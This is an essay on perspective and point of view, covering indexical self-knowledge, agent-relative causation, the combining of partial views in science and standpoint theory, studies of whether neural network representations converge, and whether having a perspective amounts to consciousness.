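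Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, and this belief was already about him, because he was that shopper. But he stopped only when he came to think "*I* am making a mess". If we replace "I" with a name or description, the thought no longer explains why he stopped. The thought "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also knew that he was John Perry. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he might even have pointed at his own reflection, said "he is making a mess", and carried on pushing his cart because he didn't realize he was looking at himself.

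In the same year, David Lewis described a more extreme case in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods know every fact about their world. They know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought that each might still not know which god he was.

A similar case can arise in the alternating ring. Robot Red is in cell 1 and robot Blue is in cell 3. Both have a complete plan that shows where each robot is, but neither can sense its own colour, and both sensors read "door". Each robot can be certain of the plan and still give a probability of only 1/2 to being Red. If Red then learns which robot it is, that probability rises to 1, but the plan does not change.

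Philosophers often treat a belief as a way of sorting possible worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. Lewis's two gods already know which possible world is theirs, so sorting worlds can't represent what they don't know. Lewis proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Each god knows that somebody lives on the tallest mountain, but doesn't know whether to ascribe that property to himself.

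Ordinary beliefs about the world fit into this scheme as well. If $P$ is the set of worlds where some claim is true, then to believe the claim is to ascribe to oneself the property shared by everyone in

$$\{\,x : x \text{ inhabits a world in } P\,\}$$

Someone who believes that snow is white takes herself to live in a world where snow is white. Every belief about what the world is like corresponds in this way to the property of living in a certain kind of world. The property of living on the tallest mountain corresponds to no such belief, because one inhabitant of a world can have it while another lacks it.

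Robert Stalnaker preferred to keep the older view of belief. In 1981 he suggested that there is another possible world exactly like the gods' own, except that the gods have swapped places, and that neither god knows which of the two worlds is actual. The gods would then be ignorant of something about the world after all. If he is right, Moore has a harder problem, because any description in purely general terms would fit both worlds, so nobody could convey the difference between them from no point of view.

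According to Lewis, the gods' ignorance does not show that a description of the world is incomplete. In *Points of View*, Moore reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, by arguing that perspective belongs only to representations and never to what they represent. On this view, "I am making a mess", said by Perry, and "John Perry is making a mess" would represent the same fact in two ways.

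Nagel found this harder to accept. A description of the world from no point of view would include the person Thomas Nagel, but it seemed to leave out that this person was him. He proposed that each of us contains an "objective self", which can conceive of the world from nowhere. To think "I am Thomas Nagel" is to recognize that the self forming this conception also sees the world through that man's eyes. But the puzzle returns with the word "this", because each of Lewis's gods could form the same conception of their world and still wonder which god was forming *this* one.

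### Is there anything special about "I"?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think philosophers have greatly exaggerated the importance of these cases. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they argue that Perry's shopper illustrates a familiar fact that has nothing to do with the first person. People can believe something about an object under one name and not under another, and this affects what they do. Suppose Lois Lane needs Superman's help and sees Clark Kent standing next to her. She won't ask him for help as Superman unless she knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Nobody concludes from this that the name "Superman" has a special role in action, and Cappelen and Dever think Perry's case gives us no better reason to conclude that "I" does.

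Cappelen and Dever also deny that every explanation of an action must include a thought about oneself. In one of their examples, a man called François is about to be shot. He wants François not to be shot and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table, so he ducks. A follower of Perry would say that he must also believe "I am François". Cappelen and Dever reply that people can perform only their own actions. François's ducking is something François can do, so he doesn't need to pick himself out first.

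Defenders of Perry, such as Dilip Ninan, answer with cases in which people agree about everything except who they are. In one such case, a bear attacks a hiker while a friend watches. Both think of the hiker by the same name, believe the same things about the scene and want the hiker to survive. The hiker curls up, while the friend runs for help. Lois's case is different, because learning one more fact about the man beside her would change what she does. Cappelen and Dever can say that the two act differently because they are able to do different things.

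The case of Red and Blue makes that answer less convincing. Suppose each robot has a button, and the engineer tells them both that Red must press its button and Blue must not. Both understand the instruction and are able to press, but neither knows whether to do so. The engineer could solve this by wiring Red so that the words "Red must press" start its motor. Red would then need no thought about itself, as Cappelen and Dever say, but only because the wiring would serve the same function as the thought "I am Red".

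Cappelen and Dever are therefore right that the shopper example alone proves little, and that an agent can act without representing itself. The robot with two rules, which moves on from walls and stops at doors, always acts this way. But an agent that acts on an impersonal description needs some connection between that description and its own body, either learned or built in by an engineer. Lois, by contrast, can go through most of her life without knowing that Clark Kent is Superman. None of this rules out knowledge from no point of view, but a shopper with only that knowledge wouldn't know that the bag to straighten is their own.

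### Causes and the position of an agent

The philosopher Huw Price raises a different worry, that people may have mistaken part of their own point of view for part of the world. If someone flips a switch and a lamp comes on, the flip seems to be the cause and the light the effect, whoever is watching. Price argues that this direction from cause to effect reflects the situation of agents, who know more about the past than the future and can act only towards the future.

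Price's main opponent is James Woodward, who explains causation through interventions. On Woodward's account, one thing causes another if taking control of the first would change the probabilities of the second, with everything else relevant held fixed. A barometer falls before a storm, but forcing its needle down would not bring a storm, so the reading isn't the cause. Woodward holds that once we have chosen what to measure, what causes what is an objective matter. Price replies that the idea of an intervention already contains an agent's point of view, because whoever intervenes treats some things as settled and others as open.

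In 1993, Price and Peter Menzies compared causation to colour, which depends partly on how human eyes work. Woodward thought this made causation too subjective, because it seemed to imply that there would be no causes without human beings.

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, answer by describing a non-human agent with a power source, an actuator, a sensor and a learning machine. The actuator does work on the world and loses free energy (energy available for doing work). The sensor gains free energy when the world does work on it. Each time the agent acts, the learning machine predicts what the sensor will register, compares the prediction with the reading and adjusts itself. When its predictions are good enough, the learning machine has a model of how the agent's actions relate to what its sensor registers.

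The agent's actuator, sensor and learning machine can each run in only one direction. The actuator and sensor give off heat whenever they return to their ready states, and the learning machine gives off heat as it learns. This heat increases entropy, a measure of disorder, in the surroundings. The agent can therefore learn only about what happens after its actuator acts and before its sensor responds. Evans and colleagues conclude that the way the agent is built will lead it to model the world as running from causes it can control to effects it can detect.

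The agent's equipment also limits which causes it can find. An agent with only a light source and a light detector will miss everything that doesn't affect light. Scientific instruments can help it find more causes, but it still has to operate them and read the results with the equipment it has. Agents with the same equipment should learn nearly the same model of the same system. Evans and colleagues call such a group a perspective, and they think agreement within it gives causal claims a kind of objectivity.

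### Would there be causes without agents?

If Woodward is right, causes exist whether or not there are agents, and at most, one has to be an agent to discover them. Price's view implies that the distinction between cause and effect itself depends on an agent's point of view. Evans and colleagues imagine two regions of the universe where entropy increases in opposite directions in time. Agents in the two regions would disagree about which events were causes and which were effects, and neither group would be mistaken.

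Causation could still be real. People in Madrid and Wellington point in nearly opposite directions when they point up, but both are right about which way is up where they are. Similarly, both groups of agents could agree on which switch positions go with which lamp states, and disagree only about which to call the cause. Jenann Ismael takes a view like this, in which the world has a fixed structure that agents divide into causes and effects according to their own limitations. Someone could even describe all this from no point of view, by saying which events count as causes for which agents. Price's view of causation is therefore compatible with Moore's argument.

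The relations an agent learns must carry information about the world, though Evans and colleagues write at one point that these relations describe only the states of the agent's learning machine. If we gave one agent a working lamp and an identical agent a broken one, they would learn different relations, and only the lamps could explain the difference.

Quantum physics may be a more serious threat to the absolute conception. Evans and colleagues suggest that an agent that measures light as an electric field would learn different causal relations from one that counts photons, even in the same surroundings. They doubt that such causal models could all fit a reality that is independent of observers. Nagel had already considered that physics might need an observer, and replied that the observer would not have to be human, or to see and feel things as humans do. Physics would then still depend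 on some point of view, though not a specifically human one.

Evans and colleagues say that their account covers a world without humans, but not a world without any agents. The comparison with colour suggests that a meteorite could still have caused a crater before there was life, although their statement sounds as if it rules this out. Leaves were green before anything had eyes, in the sense that they would have looked green to us. Similarly, the impact caused the crater in the sense that any agent with our orientation in time would have counted it as the cause.

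A realist can reply that the increase of entropy gives causation its direction, and that agents only detect it. The model fits this reply as well as it fits Price's view, because it requires entropy to be increasing around an agent before the agent can act or learn. Agents who share that direction will agree about which way causes run, whether they discovered it or supplied it. Their agreement is no better as evidence than the fact, in the egocentric predicament, that everything anyone has observed was being observed at the time.

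## Can several limited views add up to knowledge of one world?

Agents can learn more about the world by combining what they see from different vantage points, but they learn little from agreeing with each other if they share one. Suppose a world's state consists of two bits, so it is 00, 01, 10 or 11. Ines sees only the first bit and Tom sees only the second. If Ines sees a 1, she knows the state is 10 or 11. If Tom sees a 0, he knows it is 00 or 10. Once they tell each other what they saw, they both know it is 10. If Tom had also seen only the first bit, neither would have learned anything from talking.

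Each observer sorts the states into groups, and mathematicians call such a sorting a partition:

| Observer | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| Ines | {00, 01} and {10, 11} |
| Tom | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |
| Both together | {00}, {01}, {10} and {11} |

To combine two partitions $P$ and $Q$, we take every overlap between a group in $P$ and a group in $Q$:

$$P \vee Q = \{\,A \cap B : A \in P,\ B \in Q,\ A \cap B \neq \emptyset\,\}$$

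This is their common refinement, and it contains more than the two observers' separate knowledge. Ines can make four distinctions, in Ay and Löhr's sense of the word, and Tom can make four. They share the trivial ones, "any state" and "no state", so they have six between them. After they talk, they can make all sixteen, including whether the two bits are equal. But somebody has to combine what they know, and if Ines and Tom never meet, nobody knows whether the bits are equal.

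The agents' reports also have to be about the same world, but each agent is part of the other's surroundings. Ay and Löhr point out that two agents therefore have different outer worlds, which overlap. Any distinction that both agents can make is about the part they have in common.

Observers also have to know how their views are related. Suppose two robots on the paired ring, which has doors at cells 1 and 2, both read "door". If they know nothing about their relative positions, each could still be in either cell. If they know that one is a cell clockwise of the other, the robot behind must be in cell 1 and the one ahead in cell 2. Any other pair of readings would also determine their positions. On the alternating ring, neighbouring robots always get opposite readings, so sharing them doesn't help.

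What they tell each other also matters. Suppose all four states of the two-bit world are equally likely, and Ines and Tom want to know whether the bits are equal. Whatever they see, each thinks the chance is 50%. If they exchange only these opinions, they learn nothing even though they agree, but they would know the answer if they exchanged what they saw.

Two people who look at the same bit can still help each other if they sometimes misread it. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two matching readings are right almost 99% of the time. If they both read the same faulty display, the second reading adds nothing.

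### Can scientists combine their perspectives?

The philosopher Ronald Giere thought scientists are in a position like this. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), he compared scientific instruments to human eyes, which respond to only some wavelengths of light. In one of his examples, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, a CAT scanner uses X-rays to show a brain's structure, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays to show which parts of the brain are active. Each image depends on both the brain and the machine. Giere argued that theories are selective too, because scientists choose which features of the world to put into a model.

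He concluded that scientists can claim truth only relative to a perspective. They can say at most that, according to a particular theory or instrument, the world is roughly a certain way. Since no model fits its target in every respect, he preferred to call a model similar to its target in the ways that matter for some purpose.

Selectivity alone doesn't justify this conclusion. "The first bit is 1" is true even though only Ines can see that bit, and doctors can combine two partial views of a brain by laying a PET image over a CAT image. Sandra Mitchell, a more optimistic perspectivist, thinks that models can be accurate within their limits, and that scientists gain knowledge of nature by integrating them.

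The idea that truth is relative is more tempting when two claims seem to conflict. *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, a university course page, gives the example of three people in a line. The person in the middle is to the right according to one neighbour and to the left according to the other. Adding "according to" and the neighbour to each claim removes the contradiction. We can also say that the person is between the other two, which is true from any position and explains both reports.

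Critics of perspectivism think this example shows its weakness. They argue that if there is always a fact like "between" behind the different perspectives, and scientists can discover it, perspectivism is just ordinary realism with a reminder that people see things from a particular point of view. If there is no such fact, nothing makes these perspectives on the same world, and perspectivism becomes relativism.

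Anjan Chakravartty defends the realist side of this dilemma in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (2010). He argues that scientists can know a thing's dispositions, meaning how it would behave in various conditions, and that these don't depend on a perspective. For example, salt dissolves in water but not in petrol. A chemist who has only water and a chemist who has only petrol will describe salt differently, but both descriptions follow from the same set of dispositions.

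### Two models of the atomic nucleus

The dispute is harder to settle for atomic nuclei. The liquid-drop model treats a nucleus as a drop of fluid, in which protons and neutrons interact strongly with their neighbours. It predicts fairly well how tightly most nuclei hold together, and explains how a heavy nucleus can stretch and split. The shell model treats each proton and neutron as moving almost independently in a field created by the others. Unlike the drop model, it explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 50 or 82, are unusually stable.

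Margaret Morrison argued that selectivity can't explain away the conflict between these models, because they make contradictory assumptions about the same particles. If Ines and Tom both report correctly, at least one state fits both reports. But if we take both nuclear models literally, no nucleus fits both. At least one model must then be wrong about something, and physicists can't combine the two without giving up some of what they imply.

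Physicists have done part of this work. Under the Pauli exclusion principle, two protons can't occupy the same quantum state, and neither can two neutrons. Most collisions inside a nucleus would push particles into states that other particles already fill, so these collisions don't happen. Protons and neutrons can therefore move almost freely even though they interact strongly. In the 1950s, Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson also developed a model that combined the motion of single particles with the motion of the nucleus as a whole.

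This history mostly supports the realists. Physicists made progress by looking for one account of the nucleus. They could have stopped much earlier if each model had only needed to be true from its own perspective. Claims such as "nuclei with 50 protons are unusually stable" also hold whichever model a physicist prefers.

Michela Massimi defends a version of perspectivism in *Perspectival Realism* (2022). She accepts that scientific knowledge always comes from a particular history and culture, but argues, with nuclear physics as one of her cases, that it can still be knowledge of real phenomena. She describes models as "inferential blueprints". An architect's blueprint lets a plumber and an electrician work out different things about the same house, and several models can likewise help different scientists draw conclusions that others then check.

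A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this approach still lets models assign incompatible properties to one target, which a realist can't accept. Massimi had answered a similar objection in *Perspectival Modeling*, where she argues that some models are mainly for exploring. At the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, physicists can use incompatible models of hypothetical particles to decide what to look for and what they can rule out. This is a good answer for particles that may not exist, but the drop model is supposed to describe real nuclei.

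For nuclei, Massimi's best answer is probably that scientists should believe the conclusions that hold up when checked from several perspectives, without having to believe every assumption behind them. The critics could fairly call this ordinary realism about the conclusions, but Massimi also wants to explain how people with limited views reach them. Potochnik, reviewing the book in The Philosophical Quarterly, sees it as an attempt to use the variety of scientific perspectives to show how science achieves knowledge. That explanation is worth having even for someone who thinks the resulting knowledge is true from every perspective.

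### Social positions as vantage points

Nobody can live another person's life in the way a scientist can use another laboratory's instrument. Standpoint theory, which feminist scholars developed from the 1970s onwards, is about what people can learn from their positions in society. In *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), the political theorist Nancy Hartsock started from Marx's idea that workers are better placed than factory owners to understand capitalism. She argued that women's work, including housework and raising children, can similarly reveal how a male-dominated society operates.

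Standpoint theorists agree that social position affects what people notice and can find out. A wheelchair user is likely to know which buildings have steps at the entrance, while people who walk in every day may never have noticed. Sometimes people have to pool their experiences before anyone can see a pattern. In 1975, women at Cornell University compared what had happened to them at work and found that many had faced unwanted sexual attention. Each woman had known about her own case, but not that it was part of a common problem. The women and their supporters named the problem "sexual harassment".

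Many standpoint theorists also make the stronger claim that people with less power can have an advantage in understanding how power works. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who did domestic work for white families as outsiders within those households. They had to learn how their employers lived, while the employers could remain ignorant about them.

If a domestic worker could make every distinction her employer could and some others, her partition would refine his, and she would know at least as much as he does about every question and more about some. Usually, though, each knows something the other doesn't. He may know how much money the family has, and she may know how he treats people who can't complain. Neither partition then refines the other, so which of them knows more depends on the question.

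The philosopher Sandra Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that researchers should begin from the lives of marginalized people and examine their own background assumptions as carefully as their data, because researchers are least likely to question the assumptions they all share. She called this approach "strong objectivity".

One objection to standpoint theory is that women don't have a single standpoint. A rich woman and her maid may understand work very differently. Most standpoint theorists now accept this and speak of many standpoints. Another objection is that oppression can also make people less informed, for example by keeping them out of school. Alison Wylie replied that people achieve a standpoint only by thinking critically about their situation, usually with others, and that whether it gives them an advantage depends on the subject.

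A deeper problem is how to decide which standpoints are better. We seem to need an account of a society to identify the people who understand it best, and somebody must have produced that account from a standpoint. The best reply is that ordinary evidence can settle many such questions. Once a wheelchair user has pointed out a step, anyone can check that it is there. But this reply also limits the stronger claim, because a group's advantage then has to be tested on each subject.

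Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988) comes close to this position. She rejected the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere, and therefore anything like Bernard Williams's absolute conception. She also rejected relativism, because she thought treating all views as equal also lets people avoid responsibility for their own. For Haraway, objectivity comes from partial views that people can connect and criticise, and the views of oppressed people need criticism too.

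### Do neural networks converge on one picture of the world?

Experiments on neural networks can test whether learners with different views come to represent the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

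A network represents each picture or caption as a list of numbers, or a point in space. Two networks may use their numbers differently, so Huh and colleagues compared which points were close together. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Even at that score, the lists shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average.

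Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for convergence. They considered networks that learn which events tend to occur close together. In an ideal network of this kind, the similarity between events $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ near $b$. If 2% of all scenes contain waves, but 20% of scenes near a beach do, the similarity is the logarithm of 10. It doesn't matter whether the network learns this from photographs or from captions, so both kinds of network should arrive at the same similarities.

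The argument assumes that every picture and every caption fully determines the event it records. In the two-bit world, this would be like Ines seeing both bits as digits and Tom seeing both as colours, so they would know the same things and could teach each other nothing. When each sees a different bit, they can learn a lot from each other but have no reason to form the same representation. Huh and colleagues recognize the problem, noting that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

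Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) tested this limit in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* by deleting characters from captions and replacing parts of pictures with noise. The less information the pictures and captions shared, the less closely even the best-matched models agreed.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some scores of agreement between networks rise just because the networks are larger. Networks with longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and networks with more layers give researchers more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, measured the agreement that remained, and counted only agreement above that level. The correlation between agreement and language ability then fell from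 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of the overall arrangement of points, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure of shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement extends beyond local structure. They joined all the points in each model using links with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links, but the trend weakened when the links also had to be similar in length.

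A much larger test gave less support to the hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions:

| Number of pictures and captions | Average overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | Share of items with the same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In a set of only 1,024 items, there may be just one other car, so the vision and language models both choose it as the item most similar to a picture of a car. With millions of items, the vision model may choose a car in the same position and the language model a car of the same make. At this scale, vision and language models still agreed about broad categories, but two vision models, or two language models, agreed far better with each other. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language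 models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to Uexküll's Umwelten, which overlap without being the same.

Whether two networks represent the world alike also depends on which inputs they learn to treat as similar. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn to give matching representations to paired inputs. It proves that an image network and a text network will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, under three main conditions: every input determines the state of the world, both networks' pairs link the same states, and the training problem has only one best solution apart from rotations. The two representations are then like copies of a map turned at different angles, and a limited number of matched landmarks is enough to line them up.

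Two captions of the same scene make a good pair because they share the scene but not the wording. Two parts of one caption also share the writer's style, which no photograph can reveal. With good pairs, a text network with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the test with 1,024 pictures, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154. Better pairs can therefore increase agreement more than a much larger network can. But according to Koepke and colleagues, this small test mainly measures broad categories, so the result doesn't show that the networks agree on finer details.

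Balestriero and LeCun even lined up text and image networks without any matched pairs. Their method ranked the right category among the top five of 100 for 64% of pictures. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) had already described how to translate between different text models' representations without matched examples. Observers can therefore sometimes work out how their views are related without being told, if the views have enough structure in common.

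Even perfect agreement would not prove that the networks had found reality. Any number of robots on the alternating ring could converge on a model with two places, although the ring has four cells. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that a shared way of organizing information doesn't settle what two systems' representations are about. Photographs and captions aren't independent evidence, because the same interests often guide what people choose to photograph and what they choose to write about.

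Networks can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from their shared design. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On familiar materials, the models that predicted energies more accurately also agreed more closely with the best model. But on structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced almost the same representation, containing little information, because they had the same gaps.

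Agreement can be the wrong goal for someone who wants to combine different views. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports that training models for different kinds of data to form similar representations can make them perform worse when most of the useful information is in only one kind. If Ines and Tom had to describe their world identically without talking, each would have to leave out the only bit they could see.

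## Does having a point of view make something conscious?

Ines and Tom each have a point of view on the two-bit world, but so would two electronic sensors that each read one of the bits. Combining what two observers detect works the same way whether or not they are conscious. People also use "point of view" for something that only conscious beings have, so it is easy to confuse several different things.

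A camera on a tripod has a point of view in a geometrical sense, because its photographs show the scene from one place, and a tilted coin appears elliptical in them. But the camera does nothing with its position. A robot vacuum cleaner that detects a chair half a metre ahead and turns left to avoid it also has a functional point of view, because it organizes what it detects and does around its own position. A point of view is subjective if there is something it is like to occupy it, a phrase Nagel made famous in an essay about bats. Most people would say that neither the camera nor the vacuum cleaner has a subjective point of view.

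### The body as the centre of experience

Phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience as people live through it, have long held that experience always comes from a perspective. Edmund Husserl wrote that everything in space appears nearer or farther, above or below, to the right or to the left, and that the living body carries the "zero point" of all these directions. Wherever a person walks, the place she reaches becomes "here". Jean-Paul Sartre added that we don't see this centre because we are the centre.

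Gallagher (2025), in *Why a perceptual zero-point amounts to nothing*, accepts that perception is bodily but denies that it starts from a point. People see with two eyes, and their heads and bodies move. Signals from the two eyes cross over in the brain without meeting at a single spot, and several areas of the visual cortex then process them. Gallagher had earlier written with Dan Zahavi that perception and movement always go together in ordinary experience, and he now prefers to speak of many trajectories. The anatomy alone doesn't refute Husserl, who was describing how things appear, not where the brain processes them. But Gallagher also doubts that anyone experiences a point rather than a body with some thickness. That seems right, though a chair can still appear to be on the left of such a body.

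### Moving the felt self

In *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, Blanke and Metzinger (2009) proposed that a conscious being has the simplest experience of being someone if it identifies with a body as a whole, feels that it is at some place and time, and has a model of its surroundings with a geometrical origin inside that body. The being doesn't have to control the body. They thought that even an artificial system with no means of acting could meet these conditions.

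Blanke and Metzinger say a being has a weak first-person perspective if its view of the world has a geometrical origin. To have a strong one, the being must also represent itself as directed at something, such as a cup it is looking at. They hold that the strong perspective makes consciousness subjective.

Part of their evidence comes from neurological patients who see a second body of their own. In an out-of-body experience, the patient seems to be outside the physical body, usually above it, and sees it from there. Other patients feel that they are in both bodies at once, or that they jump between them. During electrical stimulation of the brain, one patient saw the room from where his body was but felt that he was about two metres behind it.

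In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007) produced a milder effect in healthy people. Each participant wore a headset that showed a body from behind, as if it stood in front of them, while an experimenter stroked the participant's back. When people saw the strokes at the same time as they felt them, they tended to feel that the body in front was their own and that they were closer to it than they really were.

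Nakul, Orlando-Dessaints and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring perceived self-location in virtual reality*, repeated this with 25 people and a computer-generated figure two metres ahead of them. The strokes on the figure's back either matched those on the participant's back or came half a second late. After two minutes the figure vanished and a ball rolled towards the participant. The screen then went black, and the participant pressed a button when she imagined that the ball had reached her. In another test, the experimenter led her two metres backwards and asked her to walk to where she had felt she was standing. Compared with tests before the stroking, her felt location had shifted by these average distances:

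| Test | Matching strokes | Delayed strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the ball | 41 cm towards the figure | 2 cm away from it |
| Walking back | 18 cm towards the figure | 13 cm towards it |

With the ball, matching strokes had a clearly larger effect than delayed ones. When people walked, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, perhaps because walking gives them new information about where their bodies are. The effect also varies between experiments. *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies* reports an average shift of 11.7 cm with matching strokes and 1.3 cm with delayed ones in one study, but no significant effect in another.

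During the stroking, participants saw the room from a viewpoint two metres behind the figure. If someone then felt that she was 41 cm further forward, her felt location no longer matched her visual viewpoint, so a geometrical point of view doesn't determine where a person feels she is. There is some doubt about what moved, though. *The Sense of 1PP-Location Contributes to Shaping the Perceived Self-location* points out that researchers often define self-location as where one's body seems to be, which may differ from where one seems to be looking from.

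The participants were conscious in every condition, so the illusion can show what shapes the experience of being somewhere, but not what makes a system conscious. Blanke and Metzinger's account has the same limit, because the body model they describe is already conscious.

### Experience without a place

Metzinger later looked for something even simpler than a minimal self. In *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), he started from the "pure consciousness" that some meditators describe. Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, collected 1,403 usable responses from meditators about such experiences. *The Quality of Consciousness*, a review of Metzinger's book, describes his "zero-person perspective" as a state in which the meditator is awake and alert but has no thoughts or perceptions, and no sense that anyone is having the experience. Losoncz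 (2025), in *Is Meditation the Royal Road that Leads to Pure Consciousness?*, adds that this state lacks any frame of reference in space or time.

If these reports are accurate, experience isn't always from a particular location. *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* describes 12 meditators who had little or no sense of their own location and often felt immersed in a space without shape or direction. In *Nothingness Is All There Is*, Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who remembered being aware during sleep, but not of anything in particular. Most of the 12 people whose reports they analysed still felt that they were "somewhere", although for five the location was indeterminate. Two reported no sense of being located anywhere.

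These are weak counterexamples. Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues chose the 12 from 573 survey respondents because their experiences seemed to fit, so the numbers don't indicate how common such states are. A phenomenologist can accept an indeterminate "somewhere", so only the few reports of no location at all count against the claim. Memory is least reliable for those reports, because someone who remembers no location may have had a faint sense of one and forgotten it. Still, because the claim includes "always", one accurate report of no location would refute it.

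Another way to defend the claim is to drop the requirement that a perspective have a location. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* notes that researchers disagree about whether an experience structured around a point of view must represent that point as the subject's location. Zahavi holds that consciousness involves a minimal self-awareness that comes before any reflection and so need not include a self-locating belief. But Metzinger's meditators seem to report losing even this minimal self-awareness. We can also learn little about a perspective without a location from the points of view of cameras and maps.

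### A robot with a lasting outlook

In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026), Hongju Pae, a researcher at the Active Inference Institute in California, has tried to build a perspective into simple artificial agents. This perspective is more like a mood than a viewpoint. Husserl distinguished what an experience is about from how a person relates to it, so one person may hope for the same thing that another fears. Similarly, an anxious person may find harmless events threatening. Pae wanted an agent with a lasting internal state that would influence everything it did, as a mood does.

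The agent moves around a 15-by-9 grid and senses the eight cells next to it. Its readings are very noisy in the left third, less noisy in the middle and almost clean on the right. It receives no rewards. It learns to predict its next reading and to favour actions that lead to smaller prediction errors, so after training it spends nearly all its time on the right.

Some of the agent's internal variables change quickly with each reading. Pae's "perspective" is a separate set of 12 numbers, $g$, which changes slowly:

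$$g_t = (1-d)\,g_{t-1} + d\,h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is a new value that the agent computes partly from its latest reading and action, and $d$ sets how far $g$ moves towards $h_t$. Training also penalizes sudden changes in $g$. The agent uses $g$ when it chooses actions, but the part of training that adjusts those choices can't change $g$.

Pae then swapped the noise levels of the left and right sides every 40 steps. A score based on $g$ rose gradually after a swap one way and fell gradually after a swap back. The randomness of the agent's choices fluctuated more quickly and depended little on the direction of the swap. Pae calls the behaviour of $g$ hysteresis and proposes it as a measurable signature of "perspective-like subjectivity".

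A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on how it reached its present conditions. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. At 20 °C, the heating is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling. Similarly, a magnet can stay magnetized after the field that magnetized it is gone.

Even a slow thermometer's reading depends on its history for a while. Suppose the reading moves a tenth of the way to the true temperature every minute. Five minutes after someone carries the thermometer into a room at 15 °C, it will read about 18 °C if it came from a room at 20 °C and about 12 °C if it came from one at 10 °C. The reading follows the same kind of rule as $g$, with $d$ equal to 0.1.

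Pae designed $g$ to change slowly, so its lag is expected. The comparison with the agent's choices is also uneven. Pae calculated the score for $g$ along the direction that best separated its average values under the two noise patterns, so any slow variable that responded to the noise would have risen after one swap and fallen after the other. Pae didn't tailor the measure of randomness in those choices this way.

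### Letting the slow variable change perception

In *Same World, Differently Given*, Pae (2026) expanded the role of $g$ so that it strengthens or weakens parts of the agent's response to each reading. The same reading can therefore produce different internal states. Pae tested this by giving trained agents 25 fixed readings, once with $g$ as it had developed and once with $g$ set to zero. The main direction of variation in the responses differed between the two conditions by a median of 25.5° over 30 runs, so $g$ was changing the pattern of the agent's responses, not just their overall strength.

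This agent also adjusts the rate at which $g$ changes, between 0.03 and 0.30. Pae uses this to answer the objection that any system with memory depends on its history. With a fixed rate of 0.05, $g$ kept growing, and with a fixed rate of 0.80, it stayed roughly level. Only with the adjustable rate did it grow and then stabilize. But the adjustable rate usually averaged between about 0.23 and 0.29, and Pae didn't test a fixed rate in that range. A fixed rate between 0.05 and 0.80 might have produced much the same curve.

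The evidence for a lasting effect of history is weaker. Pae temporarily disturbed some agents' readings, then restored normal conditions. Afterwards, the rate at which $g$ could change had fallen by a median of 0.044, compared with 0.003 in undisturbed agents, but this difference could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.075). Five of the 16 settings through which $g$ alters perception also shifted in a consistent direction. Pae measured these shifts only in disturbed agents, so they might have happened over time anyway.

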